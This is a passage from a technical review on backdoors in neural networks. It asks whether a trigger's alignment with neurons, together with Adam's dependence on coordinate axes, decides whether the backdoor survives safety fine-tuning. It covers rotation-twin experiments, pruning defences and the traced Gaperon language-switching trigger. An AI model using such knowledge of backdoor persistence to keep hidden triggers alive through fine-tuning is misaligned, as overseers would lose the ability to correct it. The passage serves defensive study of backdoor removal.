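Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This removes the part of the vector that points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so LayerNorm commutes only with rotations that keep or reverse that direction. *SliceGPT* moves the subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, which then produce vectors with zero average, and replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The conversion doesn't change the outputs, but fine-tuning can later make the matrices write along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ again, and RMSNorm will not remove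 that component. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out this difference for LoRA, and it holds for full fine-tuning too. Again, both twins need the conversion.

Many small and medium models use one matrix both as the embedding and, transposed, as the output head. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among these tied models, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among the untied ones. Rotation alone preserves the tie, because $E^\top Q^\top = (QE)^\top$, as long as the engineer rotates the shared matrix only once. Folding the final normalising step's gains into the head breaks the tie, because the head becomes $E^\top\text{diag}(\gamma)$, which is no longer the transpose of the embedding. The simplest solution is to give the head its own copy of the matrix in both twins. The rotation tool in AIMET, Qualcomm's toolkit for compressing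 models, raises an error if the embedding and head are still tied.

A stream with two coordinates is enough to check these conditions by hand. Let $h = (3, 4)$, let the reading matrix be the single row $(2, 1)$, and let

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated stream is $Qh = (0, 5)$, so this $Q$ turns a distributed signal into an aligned one. The rotated row is $(1, 2)$. With plain RMSNorm and a negligible $\epsilon$, $h$ and $Qh$ both have root-mean-square size 3.54. The output is the same before rotation, $(2\times3 + 1\times4)/3.54 = 2.83$, and after it, $(1\times0 + 2\times5)/3.54 = 2.83$.

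| Normalising step | Original output | Rotated without folding | Rotated after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, no gains | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| RMSNorm, gains (2, 1) | 4.53 | 2.83 | 4.53 |
| LayerNorm, no gains | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Elhage and colleagues trained a language model with a modified LayerNorm that had no mean subtraction and only one gain, so they could randomly rotate the trained model without first folding any gains. This LayerNorm worked as well as the ordinary kind. The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and rotation raised it very slightly on average, as one would expect from rounding. They measured loss on ordinary text, whereas the proof covers every input, including triggered ones.

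Fine-tuning a rotated model is also practical. *RoSTE* (2025) merges rotations into the weights of Pythia models (LayerNorm) and Llama models (RMSNorm), then fine-tunes them for low-precision use.

### Attention heads

An attention head turns the normalised stream vector $x$ at each token into a query $W_Qx$, a key $W_Kx$ and a value $W_Vx$. The inner product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, which controls how much of the second token's value flows to the first. For any orthogonal $S$ of the head's size, we can replace $W_Q$ with $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $SW_K$, because

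$$(SW_Qx)^\top(SW_Ky) = x^\top W_Q^\top S^\top S\,W_K\,y = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,y .$$

Singh built rotated twins this way, in small transformers without the extra normalising of queries and keys that some models use.

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which breaks this symmetry. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. For two tokens $\tau$ positions apart, the score becomes $x^\top W_Q^\top \rho_\tau W_K\,y$, where $\rho_\tau$ is the resulting rotation. Inserting $S$ preserves the score only if $S^\top \rho_\tau S = \rho_\tau$ for every distance $\tau$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that the only orthogonal matrices that satisfy this condition are those that rotate each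 pair separately.

In a head with 128 coordinates, RoPE reduces the choice of query-key rotations from 8,128 independent angles to 64. These rotations can spread a signal from one query coordinate only to its partner, so they cannot produce a distributed trigger in models that use RoPE. Two other common designs restrict the choice further. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that when several query heads share one key head, they must all use its rotation. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model also normalises queries and keys with learned gains, only sign flips remain in general. Adam is equivariant to sign flips, so they could not test whether neuron alignment matters. RoPE does not restrict rotations of the residual stream, because these cancel before the head forms its queries and keys.

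Values can be rotated much more freely than queries and keys. The head multiplies each token's value by a single number, adds the results, and applies its part of the output matrix $W_O$ to the sum. Rotating every value by an orthogonal matrix $T$ rotates the sum by $T$ too, so replacing $W_V$ with $TW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OT^\top$ leaves the head's output unchanged. RoPE does not act on values, so it does not restrict the choice of $T$. *QuaRot* rotates the values in every head with a full Hadamard matrix, which can spread a trigger signal from one value coordinate across the whole head.

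Van Breugel and colleagues point out that any invertible $T$ would preserve the outputs here if $T^{-1}$ replaced $T^\top$. The rotation test still needs an orthogonal $T$, because transforming the weights by $T$ transforms their gradient by $(T^{-1})^\top$, which equals $T$ only when $T$ is orthogonal. With any other $T$, the twins trained with SGD would also diverge, and the experiment would lose its control.

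### LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } d\times r, \qquad A \text{ is } r\times d' .$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the adapter has no effect at first.

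For any orthogonal $r$-by-$r$ matrix $U$, the pair $(BU,\,U^\top A)$ gives the same product as $(B, A)$. In a backdoored adapter, this rotation can spread a trigger from one of the adapter's $r$ internal coordinates to all of them without changing the trigger's alignment in the residual stream.

LoRA also complicates rotating the residual stream. The rotated network needs $AQ^\top$ in place of $A$ for adapters on matrices that read from the stream, and $QB$ in place of $B$ for adapters on matrices that write to it. If an experimenter gives the original and rotated networks the same random $A$ on their reading matrices, or draws a new one for each, their adapters will not correspond at the start, and the networks will diverge even when trained with SGD.

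### The limit at MLP neurons

Write $\sigma$ for the MLP neurons' nonlinearity. To rotate the neurons by a matrix $M$ without changing the outputs, we would need some matrix $M'$ with $\sigma(Mz) = M'\sigma(z)$ for every input $z$, so that the next layer could undo $M'$. For ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, a short argument rules out all mixing:

1. If every entry of $z$ is negative or zero, then $\sigma(z) = 0$, so $Mz$ can have no positive entry. Every entry of $M$ must therefore be at least zero.
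2. If every entry of $z$ is at least zero, the nonlinearity does nothing on either side, so $M' = M$.
3. Now set one neuron to 1, another to $-t$ and the rest to zero. The right side does not depend on $t$. If a row of $M$ had positive entries for both neurons, the left side would shrink as $t$ grew. Each row therefore has only one nonzero entry.

The only remaining transformations are reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. The rotation from the two-dimensional check changes the neuron values from $(3, -4)$ to $(4.8, -1.4)$. ReLU turns these into $(3, 0)$ and $(4.8, 0)$, so the matching rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ give 6 without the rotation and 4.8 with it. No folding can repair this difference, because ReLU has discarded different information in each case.

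*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the permitted matrices for several nonlinearities. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, permits only reorderings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions common in language models, permit no rescaling either. Gated feed-forward blocks multiply the nonlinear signal by a second, linear one. Each neuron in the linear part can be rescaled separately, but this does not mix neurons.

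None of these changes lets the rotation test check whether neuron alignment matters. Adam and SGD are equivariant to reordering, and rescaling is not orthogonal. Rotating the residual stream changes a trigger neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but the incoming weights stay in one row and the trigger still activates a single neuron. The test therefore covers only alignment in the residual stream.

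Even fewer rotations preserve behaviour in convolutional networks, which much backdoor research has used. Their coordinates are channels, and in ordinary designs a nonlinearity follows almost every layer. Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer network that classified small images with about 87% accuracy, transformed the channels of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The later layers recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. Residual networks also have a residual stream, but a standard ResNet-50 applies ReLU to it after every block. Removing that ReLU would still not make the stream free to rotate, because these networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its own statistics.

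### Rotating the optimiser's axes

Weights that do not allow a function-preserving rotation can still take part in a related experiment, which leaves the network alone and rotates its gradients. Zhang, Maes and colleagues use this procedure at each training step, with a fixed rotation $R$:

1. Run the unrotated network forwards and backwards to get the gradient $g$.
2. Rotate the gradient to $Rg$.
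3. Give $Rg$ to Adam, which updates its two running averages and returns a step $u$.
4. Rotate the step back to $R^\top u$.
5. Add $R^\top u$ to the weights.

For example, take a gradient of $(3, 4)$ on two weights and use the earlier $Q$ as $R$. The rotated gradient is $(0, 5)$. Adam's first step turns this into $(0, 1)$, and rotating back gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weights fall by 0.6 and 0.8 times the learning rate, whereas ordinary Adam would lower both by the full learning rate. SGD would move them by the same amounts with or without the rotation, since $R^\top R\,g = g$.

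To mix the MLP neurons in this way, Adam receives $RG$ in place of $G$, the gradient of the MLP's input matrix, which has one row per neuron. The output matrix has one column per neuron, so its gradient $G$ becomes $GR^\top$. A rotation of all 124 million weights in the GPT-2 that Zhang, Maes and colleagues trained would have about $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries, far too many to store, so they rotated the weights in smaller blocks and shuffled weights between blocks. A single feed-forward layer of that model has 3,072 neurons, so a full rotation of its neurons needs only 9.4 million entries.

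If $R$ applies $Q$ to the stream side of every matrix, the procedure matches ordinary Adam on a network whose stream has been rotated by $Q$, apart from rounding, so comparing the two runs is a good test of the code. If $R$ instead rotates the MLP neurons, there is no equivalent rotated network. The procedure then changes the axes along which Adam scales its steps, but the network starts with the same weights and the trigger stays on the same neuron. A change in how fast the backdoor fades would show that Adam's axes matter for that trigger, but it would not show how fast the backdoor would fade if the trigger were spread over many neurons.

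## Rotation experiments on networks without backdoors

Several teams have rotated ordinary networks, or the axes in which Adam works, and measured what changed. They found that Adam favours some axes over others in a trained transformer, and that twins trained with Adam end up with different weights. There is much less evidence that the twins behave differently, which matters because a backdoor's survival depends on behaviour.

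### Measuring a privileged basis

Some residual-stream coordinates in transformers can be up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In a typical layer of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For one activation vector with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and average $\bar x$,

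$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2} .$$

The fourth power makes the largest coordinates dominate. A vector with one nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of about 1,278. A vector whose coordinates all have the same size, half positive and half negative, has a kurtosis of 1.

Random directions fall in between, because their coordinates look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding several random directions together gives the same value. If a network represents its features along random directions, the average kurtosis over many tokens should be about 3. A higher value means the basis is privileged. A value of 3 doesn't prove that the basis isn't privileged, because features whose own values are normally distributed would give 3 in any basis.

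The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts. But kurtosis describes the whole activation vector, so a high value doesn't show whether any one signal, such as a trigger's, lies on the large coordinates.

### How suspicion fell on Adam

When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with their modified LayerNorm, the tails were as heavy as before or slightly heavier, which suggests that the normalising step, an obvious possible cause, was not responsible for them.

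Another possible explanation was that training learns to keep large and small signals in separate coordinates, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. To test this, the team trained two models with fixed random rotations inserted between the layers and the residual stream. The shared-rotation model used one rotation for every read from the stream and its transpose for every write. The independent-rotations model used a different rotation each time. Both models trained about as well as the baseline, which would be unlikely if transformers needed special axes for precision.

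In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared after the activations passed through the rotation into an MLP block. The independent-rotations model had only small tails at that point, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the large coordinates emerge when all the layers compute in the same axes and reinforce one another. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes.

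Replacing Adam with SGD tests this more directly. A transformer with 12 million weights, trained with Adam on short synthetic children's stories, reaches an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of more than 100. The same transformer trained with SGD and momentum stays at about 0. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison is practical only for a small model. The comparison shows that Adam causes the large coordinates in this model, but Adam and SGD differ in more than their dependence on axes. A run with scalar-Adam would test whether that dependence or some other difference is responsible.

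Most features need not lie along single axes, even when a few coordinates are very large. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 residual-stream coordinates. A dictionary of features learned from one copy did worse than guessing the average when applied to another copy's activations. After a single fitted rotation, it worked nearly as well as a dictionary learned from the second copy. The fitted rotations looked random, so each training run apparently puts similar features in different directions.

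This shows why the rotation test needs twins. Two separately trained networks differ by an unknown rotation as well as by everything else that happened during training. It does not settle how well the features line up with the axes, because a random reordering of 512 coordinates is about as far from the identity matrix as a random rotation is, and reordering does not affect how Adam trains.

### Slower training in rotated axes

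The large coordinates could be a harmless side effect of Adam. If the stored axes did not help Adam, rotating them would not slow training. Zhang, Maes and colleagues tested this by rotating Adam's axes while leaving the network unchanged. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights on web text for 100,000 steps, and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on ImageNet photographs for 100 epochs. How much training slowed depended on which weights the rotation mixed.

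| Weights mixed by the rotation | Effect on training with Adam |
|---|---|
| Those leading into the same neuron | No slowdown; GPT-2 improved slightly |
| Those leaving the same neuron | Some slowdown |
| All weights in a layer | More slowdown |
| All weights in the network | 16% slower for GPT-2, 96% slower for the vision transformer |

As expected from the proof, the same rotation made no difference to SGD when the team switched off FlashAttention, a fast attention routine that amplifies rounding errors. Other values of Adam's constant $\beta_2$ did not close the gap. The large runs were too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so the 16% figure has no error bar.

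Zhang, Maes and colleagues also rotated one type of layer at a time in GPT-2. The embedding contributed most to the slowdown, followed by the attention value matrices, while most other types contributed little. Mixing the weights of different tokens caused the damage in the embedding, since rotating within each token's vector had no noticeable effect. The team suspects that token frequency is responsible. A rare token's weights seldom receive a gradient, and Adam can give them a suitable step size only if they aren't mixed with the weights of common tokens.

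Every 250 steps, the team computed new axes from each layer's gradient, much as SOAP does. Adam trained GPT-2 faster when the parameters were rotated into these axes than when they were left in the axes they are stored in. The stored axes are still better than random ones.

Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same web text and found a larger penalty. Adam in rotated axes learned more slowly than scalar-Adam, which uses one shared step size instead of a separate one for each weight. Tripling the peak learning rate helped ordinary Adam but made rotated Adam worse.

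They also varied the amount of rotation, which matters here because alignment is a matter of degree. Their test problem was a bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 coordinates, much steeper along some axes than others. After 100 steps at the best learning rate for each case, the average losses over ten random starts were:

| Optimiser and rotation | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Adam, no rotation | 0.00002 |
| Adam, smallest rotation | 0.00066 |
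| Adam, second rotation | 0.00134 |
| Adam, third rotation | 0.00183 |
| Adam, largest rotation | 0.00254 |
| Scalar-Adam, any rotation | 0.00405 |

The smallest rotation raised Adam's final loss about 33-fold, which removed most of its advantage in relative terms. So in this problem, a signal mostly along one axis can behave quite differently under Adam from a signal exactly along it.

Xie and colleagues explain the penalty by how strongly the coordinates interact. Adam scales each coordinate's update separately, which works best when changing one coordinate hardly affects the gradient on the others. They summed the absolute sizes of all these interactions, including each coordinate's effect on its own gradient. On a common scale, the total was 2.4 for GPT-2 trained normally and 14.4 for GPT-2 trained in rotated axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found that this measure matched performance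 for some rotations but not for those that mix only the weights leading into one neuron. In their experiments, they could predict performance better from how evenly each update stretches a weight matrix's different directions, the property that Muon enforces.

The evidence on convolutional networks is mixed. Rotation hardly affected a ResNet-50 that Zhang, Maes and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on small images for only 20 epochs, and rotation raised its training loss from 0.036 to 0.049 at a batch size of 256. They kept the training short to bring out differences in speed, and this may explain why the results differ. A rotation test on an image classifier could therefore find no effect even if one exists in language models.

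### Why some rotated models lost nothing

The two rotated models that Elhage and colleagues trained performed as well as their baseline, but rotation clearly slowed the others. None of these papers explains the difference, which probably arose because the rotations mixed different weights.

In the shared-rotation model, the rotation on every write cancels the rotation on every read. With a normalising step that commutes with rotations, and with the embedding and output head rotated too, the loss is the same function of the stored weights as in the baseline. Adam then receives the same gradients and takes the same steps, apart from rounding. The model was a good test of the rounding hypothesis, its purpose, but it could not have shown whether rotating Adam's axes harms training, because it would have matched the baseline however strongly Adam depended on the axes.

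The rotations in the independent-rotations model do not cancel, so Adam worked in unrelated axes from layer to layer. But they act only on the stream side of each matrix. In matrices that read from the stream, they mix weights leading into the same neuron, and in the embedding they mix weights within one token's vector. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found that both kinds of mixing caused almost no slowdown, except in the value matrices. The rotations mix weights leaving the same neuron only in matrices that write to the stream, and this kind of mixing caused some slowdown. They never mix weights across tokens or layers, which caused the largest slowdowns.

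A function-preserving rotation of the residual stream also acts only on the stream side, so twins in the rotation test should differ much less in overall training speed than the 16% figure suggests. A trigger's signal could still be unusually sensitive, because it occupies one direction in the stream, while training speed depends on all of them.

### Four kinds of twin

Training curves can hide differences between networks that learn equally fast, so Singh compared the networks themselves. Each network had four kinds of twin, all trained on the same data in the same order except where the starting weights were meant to differ completely:

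- The **gauge twin** starts with each attention head's query and key weights rotated by the same random matrix, which leaves its outputs unchanged. ("Gauge" is a term from physics for a change of description with no observable effect.)
- The **identity twin** goes through the same code with a rotation that does nothing. Any difference from the original would reveal a bug.
- The **noise twin** has no rotation, but random changes of about $10^{-7}$ in its weights. It shows how far tiny numerical errors can grow.
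- The **different-init twin** starts from unrelated random weights and shows how far apart two separate runs end up.

An optimiser depends on the axes if its gauge twins drift apart more than its noise twins do.

In the main experiment, two-layer transformers learned addition modulo 47, where sums wrap around at 47 as hours do at 12. The table shows the distance between two networks' output scores on held-out problems, relative to the size of the scores.

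| Optimiser and twin | Before training | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0036 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| SGD, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0000003 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| Scalar-Adam, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| Muon, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.023 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.040 | 0.87 |

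With Adam, the gauge twins were about 10,000 times further apart than the noise twins after a single step. By the end, the products of the gauge twins' query and key weights differed by 56%. Rotating a head doesn't change this product, so the twins had learned different attention patterns, and no rotation of the heads could make them match.

The Muon rows show why the noise twin is necessary. Muon is equivariant, yet its gauge twins ended far apart. Its noise twins did too, so numerical instability explains the drift. Other equivariant optimisers can also drift over longer training. When Singh trained six-layer networks to convergence with scalar-Adam, the gauge twins ended 1.8 apart and the noise twins 1.7. In a long rotation test with SGD or scalar-Adam, the distance between gauge twins should therefore be compared with the distance between noise twins, rather than with zero.

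Across six pairs of twins trained with Adam, the two networks' final output scores were 0.69 to 0.80 apart, but their accuracy on held-out problems never differed by more than 0.23 percentage points. That accuracy was only about 40%, so both twins got most of these problems wrong, and they could make different mistakes while being equally accurate. The training problems had not taught either twin the right answers to the held-out ones. Similarly, safety fine-tuning without triggers doesn't specify how a network should respond to a trigger, so twins could respond differently to triggers while doing equally well on ordinary inputs.

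In another of Singh's experiments, on twelve matrix-recovery problems, rotating the starting weights changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size but hardly changed the average error. The error went from 0.544 to 0.537, well within the variation between problems. Singh notes that the random starting weights had no preferred direction, so no basis could be better than the others on average. But a backdoored language model starts fine-tuning with weights that Adam has already shaped, and the axes they are stored in may well be special. The average over random starts therefore doesn't tell us what rotation would do to its backdoor.

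The attention experiments rotated only the query and key weights. Rotating the residual stream would change the weights on every path into and out of it, including the MLP blocks, so the twins could diverge by more or by less.

### LoRA twins

Singh applied the same protocol to rank-8 LoRA adapters trained on frozen networks for modular addition and for predicting text one character at a time.

After one Adam step, the gauge twins' products $BA$ were 0.79 apart, compared with 1.4 for adapters with unrelated starting weights. The gap appears after a single step because $B$ starts at zero and that step creates the entire product. With SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon, the twins' products differed only by rounding error.

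On modular addition, the distance between the twins trained with Adam grew to 0.97 by the end of training. On text it shrank to 0.28, compared with 1.3 for unrelated adapters. The twins' held-out losses stayed within 0.046 nats of each other on modular addition and 0.0008 nats on text. Averaging the two text adapters' products raised the loss by less than 0.00001 nats. So the axes the optimiser uses can strongly affect an adapter's first step, but the twins can still finish with almost the same average performance.

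This gives less reason to expect a large difference in backdoor survival, at least when LoRA fine-tuning runs long enough for the twins to come closer together. The difference might be larger in a short run, because the backdoor could fade during the early steps, when the products are furthest apart. Measuring the attack success rate only at the end would miss such a difference.

### Fine-tuning copies of a pretrained model

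The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from averaging the weights of two trained networks. If their solutions are compatible, the merged network performs about as well as they do. Singh defines the loss increase from merging as the merged network's held-out loss minus the average loss of the two originals. Before averaging, Singh rotates each attention head in one network to match the other network as closely as possible, so that the original rotation does not count as a difference.

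Merging gauge twins trained from scratch on text with Adam raised the loss by 0.052 nats. Merging the noise twins did not raise the loss, so the rotation had led Adam to a less compatible solution. But merging networks with unrelated starting weights raised the loss by 1.72 nats, about 33 times as much.

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so Singh also trained a single network first, made two copies, rotated one and trained both for another 1,500 steps. Merging the copies raised the loss by 0.035 to 0.048 nats with no shared training, and by 0.026 to 0.059 nats with 25 or 50 shared steps. After 100 shared steps the increase was only 0.002 to 0.003 nats, and after 300 the merged network was slightly better than the two copies. On modular addition, 25 shared steps were enough to eliminate the increase.

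Copies of a pretrained model share a much longer history than that. Singh rotated the heads of the public GPT-2-small model and fine-tuned rotated and unrotated copies on Shakespeare for 500 steps. At a standard learning rate, fine-tuning with Adam substantially reduced the held-out loss, from 4.577 to 3.548 nats. Merging the copies still did no harm, as the merged model's loss was 0.00007 nats lower than the copies' average. At ten times the learning rate, it was 0.046 nats lower.

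Safety fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model and often lasts only hundreds or thousands of steps. If the rotated and unrotated copies stay this compatible, their backdoors may fade at the same rate even though Adam takes different steps in each. That outcome is more likely given the GPT-2 result than given the modular-addition result alone.

The text twins that shared 300 training steps merged without losing performance, but their query-key products were still 0.28 apart, compared with 0.54 for twins with no shared training. Singh concludes that merging without losing performance does not mean that the twins found the same solution.

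Average loss is also a poor measure of rare behaviour. If two copies of a model differ by 5 nats on one token in every 100,000 and agree on everything else, their average losses differ by only 0.00005 nats, which is smaller than the merging result for GPT-2. If a test text such as Shakespeare contains no triggers, two copies could have the same loss on it even if one produces a backdoor's payload on every triggered input and the other never does. None of these rotation studies measured a behaviour that depends on a rare input.

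## Studies of where triggers are stored in a network

Neuron alignment can explain why some backdoors outlast others only if backdoors vary in how closely they align with neurons. If training always spread a trigger over thousands of coordinates, a random rotation would turn one distributed trigger into another, and Adam twins would probably lose the backdoor at similar rates. Researchers have traced triggers to particular neurons, attention heads and directions, but apparently nobody has published how a trigger's signal is distributed across the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream.

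### The dormant-neuron account

The oldest explanation comes from image and speech classifiers. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three backdoors, including one that made a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. In the last convolutional layer, they found neurons (here, channels) that were inactive on clean inputs but active on triggered ones.

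They then deleted neurons from that layer, starting with the least active on clean inputs. The first deletions had no effect. Once they had deleted 68% to 82% of the neurons, depending on the network, the attack success rate fell sharply while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level.

Silence would also explain why fine-tuning fails. A ReLU neuron with input $x$ computes $a = \max(0,\, w^\top x + b)$ and adds $a\,v$ to the next layer's input $z$. The gradients on its incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $v$ are

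$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\mathbf 1[a>0]\;x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z},$$

where $\mathbf 1[a>0]$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If the neuron is silent on every clean input, both gradients are exactly zero, the condition under which alignment should protect a trigger from Adam.

Liu and colleagues also found evidence against this account. They trained a second set of networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and these backdoors worked nearly as well. If silence protects a backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data should remove more of the backdoors that share neurons with clean behaviour. The attack success rates before and after fine-tuning were:

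| Network | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor sharing the clean neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign network followed the prediction. The face network had clearly visible silent neurons, yet fine-tuning removed its backdoor completely.

Fine-tuning can also fail to remove a backdoor when backdoor neurons receive as much gradient as the others. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studied an image classifier with a backdoor triggered by a second picture blended faintly over the whole image. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning on a small clean dataset, the attack success rate had only fallen from 97.7% to 82.2%. Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional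 layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, then measured each neuron's gradient on one clean batch. All the gradients were small, and those on backdoor-related neurons were not noticeably smaller than the rest. They suggest that the network already fitted the clean data so well that fine-tuning had little left to change. If so, alignment should make little difference to backdoor survival under Adam.

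Zhu and colleagues also noticed that backdoor-related neurons tend to have large weight norms. Their defence therefore fine-tunes the network to keep its loss low even when its weights are disturbed, and it disturbs large weights most.

Later work found exceptions to both patterns. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted filters one at a time from classifiers with six kinds of backdoor. Deleting some filters damaged both the backdoor and clean accuracy, so those filters contributed to both. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports the same overlap. Most backdoor filters Li and colleagues examined had larger norms than clean filters of equal importance to the clean task, but some newer attacks produced backdoor filters with small norms.

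These results show that backdoors in convolutional networks differ in how much they rely on dedicated neurons. They provide little evidence about the residual stream of a language model.

### A trigger traced through Gaperon-8B

One of the most thoroughly mapped backdoors in a language model is a harmless one in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words during pretraining. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French, and it works 98.9% of the time in the version with eight billion weights.

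Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, located the mechanism by activation patching:

1. Run the model on a triggered prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Replace the trigger's token vectors with noise and run the model again, so that it prefers English.
3. Repeat the second run, but restore the saved activation of one component.

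They measured the model's preference for French by $D$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The component's share of the effect is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{noise}}} .$$

The model first has to combine the trigger's nine tokens into one signal at the last token's position, which it does in layers 3 to 7 of its 32. The top ten attention heads in these layers together recover 20% to 25% of the effect, and no single head recovers more than about 3%.

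The residual stream then carries the signal through the middle layers, and no single component builds on it. Corrupting the stream at the last token's position in any layer removes nearly all of the preference for French. Yet classifiers trained to recognise French from the model's activations label the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. Their evidence is limited because they could not find a stable French direction in many of those layers.

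In the last layer, the MLP block turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect. The attention block in layer 17 accounts for another 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts.

Kulumba and colleagues call the first stage distributed because many heads contribute to it, which does not mean that the trigger is distributed over coordinates. If ten heads all wrote to coordinate 7 of the stream, the trigger would be neuron-aligned. Even a single head could make it distributed over coordinates by writing along a random direction. The patching treated the last MLP as one component, so the 62% figure does not show whether that MLP uses three neurons or thousands.

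The Gaperon trigger also uses some of the same heads as ordinary language processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, listed the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most to the output language when no trigger was present. Across three model sizes and two target languages, the lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. Clean text therefore uses some of the trigger's heads, so fine-tuning can send gradients through them. But the shared heads they name for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, long after the heads that assemble the trigger, and those earlier heads could still be more specialised.

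### Backdoors that follow one direction

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The team looked for features that detected the trigger, then removed them to see whether the model stopped switching language.

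In layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature of the attention output distinguished triggered from untriggered text perfectly, but removing the selected attention features had no effect on the language switch. Removing features of the residual stream reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3% in one run, and the share that continued in German after a second trigger from 92% to zero in another. A neuron that activates whenever the trigger appears may therefore contribute nothing to the payload, so a measure of trigger location should count effects as well as activations.

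These were the best results from many autoencoders trained on text with extra triggers. When Antoun and colleagues instead used the ordinary training mixture, in which triggers were about fifty times rarer, the largest reduction for French in that layer was 38 percentage points. How compact a backdoor looks can therefore depend on which autoencoder is used.

Backdoors in image transformers can also depend on one direction. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, averaged the difference between a model's activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images. They scaled the result to a unit vector $r$ and removed that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

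$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^\top W .$$

Across 33 models, this edit reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a blended-image trigger in models trained on one of the three datasets.

Neither experiment shows whether the direction is neuron-aligned. If an engineer rotates the stream by $Q$, $r$ becomes $Qr$ and the same edit gives $QW - Qr\,r^\top Q^\top QW = QW_{\text{new}}$, which is a rotated copy of the edited matrix. The edit therefore works equally well whether $r$ has one nonzero coordinate or thousands. Antoun and colleagues have released their autoencoders, so anyone can check how the Gaperon features are spread over the stored coordinates.

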